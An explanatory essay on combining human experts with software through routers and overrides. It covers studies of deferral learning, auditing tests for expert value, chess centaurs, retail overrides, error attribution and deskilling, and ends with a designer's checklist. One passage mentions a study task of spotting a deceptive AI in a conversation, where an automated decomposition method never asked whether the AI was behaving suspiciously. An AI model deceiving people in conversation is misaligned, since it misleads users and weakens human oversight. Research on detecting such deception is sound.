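Unrecorded information is one of the best reasons to ask an expert, but it can also mislead the router, the software that assigns each decision to the expert or the policy. Suppose a football coach goes for it on fourth down only when a key defender is limping, and succeeds 70% of the time. If nobody records the limp, the policy would learn that going for it works 70% of the time and would recommend it against healthy defenders too. The router relies on the same inflated estimate, so it would assign these decisions to the policy instead of the coach.

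Gao and colleagues relax the second assumption for yes-or-no choices. If people always make the same choice in a given kind of case, the algorithm treats the alternative as worse. This worked well on posts that crowdworkers had checked for offensive language. Where the crowdworkers almost always made the same choice, they earned an average of 0.48 out of a possible 0.5, and where they were nearly evenly split, they earned 0.04. But unanimous experts can be wrong. In Romer's data, teams 2 yards from the goal line kicked on all nine fourth downs, so the algorithm would have treated kicking as the right choice.

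In the main test with real people, five crowdworkers had labelled text from biomedical papers. A correct label earned one point, and the researchers varied the cost of asking a person:

| Cost of asking | People alone | Software alone | Policy and router trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 250.3 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 237.5 |
| 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 239.7 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 230.3 |

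When people's time was free, the team matched people working alone. At a cost of 0.05, it beat them by 2.2 points, which is less than the margin of error on the people's score (4.2). The gain was clear at a cost of 0.1, where the team beat the software by 8.5 points and people by more. On another dataset, labelled by 18 workers, joint training at a cost of 0.3 scored 79.2, compared with 66.5 for the software and 53.8 for people.

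When labour was counted as free, a version of the router that could choose between individual workers raised the score from 250.3 to 270.4, partly by never asking the worst of the five. But always asking the best worker, who was right 93% of the time, would probably have scored higher, at about 279 points on the roughly 300 test cases.

Labelling text is not a multi-agent task, but chess is. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, paired Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, which learned by self-play. Neither looked ahead. When they disagreed about a move, a router chose between them. With two partners of similar strength, the average scores against a third program (1 for a win, half for a draw) were:

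| Who made the choice | Score |
|---|---|
| Maia played alone | 0.40 |
| Leela played alone | 0.35 |
| A strong chess program | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| A router trained on the results of games | 0.54 |
| A router that could simulate both partners and the opponent | 0.80 |

The strong chess program would have scored 0.94 playing the games itself, but it chose between the partners less well than a router that had no access to their proposed moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the program evaluated each move as if a strong player would continue the game, when Maia or Leela would have to. If human managers make the same mistake, the best expert in a field may not be the best person to decide who should handle each task.

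The gains shrank as the researchers used stronger versions of Leela. In the two most uneven teams, neither the trained router nor the chess program did better than Leela alone, although the simulating router showed that there was still something to gain. As software improves, useful human contributions may thus become hard to find before they disappear. (Maia is a human proxy, so the experiment doesn't show how a real player would cope with choosing only some of the moves in a game.)

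### Do the experts add anything?

Before building a router, an organisation can check whether its experts know anything that the model's inputs leave out. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this question into a statistical test:

1. Find pairs of past cases with the same recorded data, or nearly the same.
2. In each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions.
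3. Measure how accurate the predictions are after the swaps, and repeat the whole procedure many times.
4. Compare the expert's real predictions with the shuffled ones. If the real ones are more accurate than nearly all of them, the expert was using information that the recorded data do not contain.

In a hypothetical test, a doctor is given ten pairs of patients with identical records and predicts which one patient in each pair will need treatment. Exactly one patient in each pair turns out to need it. If the doctor had no information beyond the records, each prediction would be a guess, and the chance of picking the right patient in at least nine pairs would be 11/1,024, or about 1%.

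Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors appeared to use information missing from a standard risk score, even though the score was arguably more accurate than they were. Software can therefore beat experts on average without making them redundant. In a follow-up, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Raghavan and Shah look for groups of cases that a model cannot tell apart and use people's judgement within those groups.

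If the test's pairs match only roughly, the expert may be responding to a recorded difference that the matching ignored. The test also requires outcomes that the expert's decision does not change, which seriously limits its use in multi-agent tasks. For example, a coach's decision to punt determines what happens next. The coach could still take the test by writing down a forecast, such as the chance of gaining 3 yards, for plays that someone else chooses.

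Experts who pass the test may still not improve any decisions. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, point out that extra information is worth something only if it changes the action. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of disease at 30%, and a doctor's opinion would raise it to 45% in 40% of cases and lower it to 20% in the rest. If the threshold for treatment is 50%, no such patient is treated whatever the doctor says, and if it is 10%, all of them are. The doctor's opinion can change the decision only if the threshold lies between 20% and 45%.

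Let V(b) be the value of the best action when the probability is b, and let a₀ be the action that looked best before anyone asked the expert. Then:

value of asking = average of [ V(b after asking) − value of a₀ at b after asking ]

In the example, suppose that treating a sick patient earns 3 points, leaving a healthy one alone earns 2, and mistakes earn nothing. Treating is then the better choice when the probability of illness is above 40%. When the doctor raises the probability to 45%, treating is worth 1.35 points on average and not treating 1.10, so the opinion gains 0.25 points. This happens 40% of the time, so asking gains 0.1 points on average and is worthwhile only if the doctor's time is worth less than that.

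Shah and colleagues tested this with five radiologists, 500 chest X-rays and a model that looked for five conditions. When false alarms and missed conditions counted equally, a radiologist's opinion tended to be more useful for the decision in cases where it added more information (an average correlation of 0.48). When a false alarm counted five times as much as a missed condition, with the same radiologists and images, the radiologist's opinion had any estimated value for decisions in only 7 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. Even among the tenth of cases where a radiologist disagreed most with the model, asking the radiologist would not have improved the decision 97% of the time.

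Experts can also contribute useful information without making any decisions. Suppose that a disease is present half the time, and that a doctor and a program with independent evidence each put its probability at 80%. Each one's evidence multiplies the odds by 4, so together they raise the odds from 1 to 1 to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. A router that chooses one of the two answers would give only 80%, as would an average. Ferrario proves that, for yes-or-no predictions, a method whose output always lies between its members' probabilities can't beat whichever member is better on a given case. If experts can state their estimates, it may be best to give those estimates to the model as another input.

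### When people copy the software

Many systems show people the software's answer and let them decide. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 420 online participants and 1,886 questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025.

On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the human participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best router, which used both sides' confidence to choose between their answers, reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points that the study was far too small to confirm. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions these were, and was no better than chance on the deception questions.

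The researchers then looked at the questions on which the AI was least confident, 122 of which were in the test set. Participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. The help clearly made people more accurate, but they beat the AI by only two answers out of 366, which is hardly evidence of complementarity.

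Participants improved mostly by copying the AI. When the AI was right, its assistance raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, which is when an organisation most needs a human check, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

Another method split each question into smaller ones and asked people only those the AI was unsure about. It helped with long documents and fact-finding. But when the task was to spot a deceptive AI in a conversation about gardening, the software produced sub-questions about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

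None of the participants were chosen for their expertise. Specialists might catch more of the AI's mistakes, although a stronger model would also make fewer of them.

### Merchants who overrule the software

The best way to test whether overrides help is to allow some, prevent others and compare the results. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a field experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. Overall, their overrides significantly reduced profit.

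Kesavan and Kushwaha found that merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products. This fits the argument about small samples, since a growing product has a shorter sales history and its past sales are a poor guide to its future sales. The retailer could therefore allow overrides only for growing products.

Columbia Business School's *dealing data* describes a company that let local staff adjust its prices. An analysis estimated that optimised central pricing for each market could have raised profit by up to 27%. Nobody tried those prices on customers, so the estimate is weaker evidence than the experiment.

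Overrides can lower performance even when people catch a large share of the software's errors, because good software makes few errors. Suppose each of the 1,000 decisions discussed earlier is a yes-or-no choice. The software gets 942 right and 58 wrong. A reviewer who checks everything and spots half of the mistakes corrects 29. If the same reviewer wrongly overrules 5% of the correct decisions, that adds 47 mistakes, and the number of correct decisions falls from 942 to 924. To improve on the software's results, this reviewer would have to overrule fewer than about 3% of its correct decisions.

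The reviewer also has to look at all 1,000 cases. A router that sends only 160 of them to a person requires much less human attention, but then nobody sees the mistakes the software makes with high confidence, such as driving between the cones into a closed lane.

### Correcting the wrong decision

People can learn when to override software only if they can tell which decision caused a bad result. That is hard when several programs give advice and the result is delayed. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with 26 people who each played six rounds of a naval battle game.

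Each player had five aircraft and up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one program recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many to send to attack the enemy's. The player made the final decision. Neither program gave the best available advice. Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defence, and players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time.

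Players often changed when they attacked after a bad result, and changed less after a good one. Those who had attacked early tended to hold their aircraft back in the next game but left their defence as it was. Becoming more cautious after a loss was sensible, but they changed a decision that mattered less.

The sample was small, the players were not professional commanders, and the researchers had to sort complicated games into a few strategies. Still, the problem should be familiar to anyone who has managed a football team or a group of driverless cars. People in these settings don't get the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein say they need to develop expert intuition, so more experience of the same kind may not help. A designer could replay a lost game in simulation, changing one decision at a time, and show the player which change would have helped.

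### Skills that people stop using

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice people need for the difficult cases it leaves to them. Later evidence suggests that some skills fade more than others.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan its instruments fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the usual map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. Those who let their minds wander while the automation flew did worse on these tasks.

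Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads could explain part of the fall.

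Neither study involved a learned policy in a multi-agent task, and a driver or air traffic controller might lose skill faster or more slowly. In the routing example, if people's accuracy on the 70 unusual cases they receive falls from 85% to 70%, the organisation makes 10.5 fewer correct decisions in every 1,000. Sending people another 100 routine cases for practice would result in 3 fewer correct decisions and take about 8 hours, at five minutes per case. If the practice kept their accuracy at 85%, it would easily be worthwhile. But routine cases may not be the right practice for unusual ones, and simulated emergencies could be better.

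### Checks before anyone gets the final say

A designer can test most of this before the system goes into full use:

1. **Score people alone, software alone and both together on the same cases.** The people should be those who will do the job, and the score should count what the organisation cares about, including rare disasters. If the team does worse than its better member, that member should decide alone.
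2. **Check whether experts add information, and whether it would change the action.** The experts should write down their forecasts before seeing the software's answer, because otherwise they may simply copy it.
3. **Compare the router with random selection.** If it passes on 160 cases, it should catch far more of the software's mistakes than 160 cases chosen at random would.
4. **Test people on the cases they will receive, at the worst time.** This means the router's selection, the real time limit and a day when hundreds of requests arrive together.
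5. **Randomise some overrides.** Where it is safe, people record each override they want to make, and a coin toss decides whether it takes effect. If overrides raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, it takes about 400 of them, half of which take effect, for the difference to reach two standard errors. Where a wrong decision could injure someone, the comparison belongs in a simulator.
6. **Let the other parties adapt.** An opponent who discovers that unusual cases go to a slow human queue can create unusual cases on purpose. Partners may also behave differently once they know which decisions a person makes. Tests with recorded behaviour will miss both.
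7. **Repeat the tests after every major software update, and at regular intervals in between.** An update can remove the errors that people used to catch or introduce new ones, and people's own accuracy may have changed since the last test.
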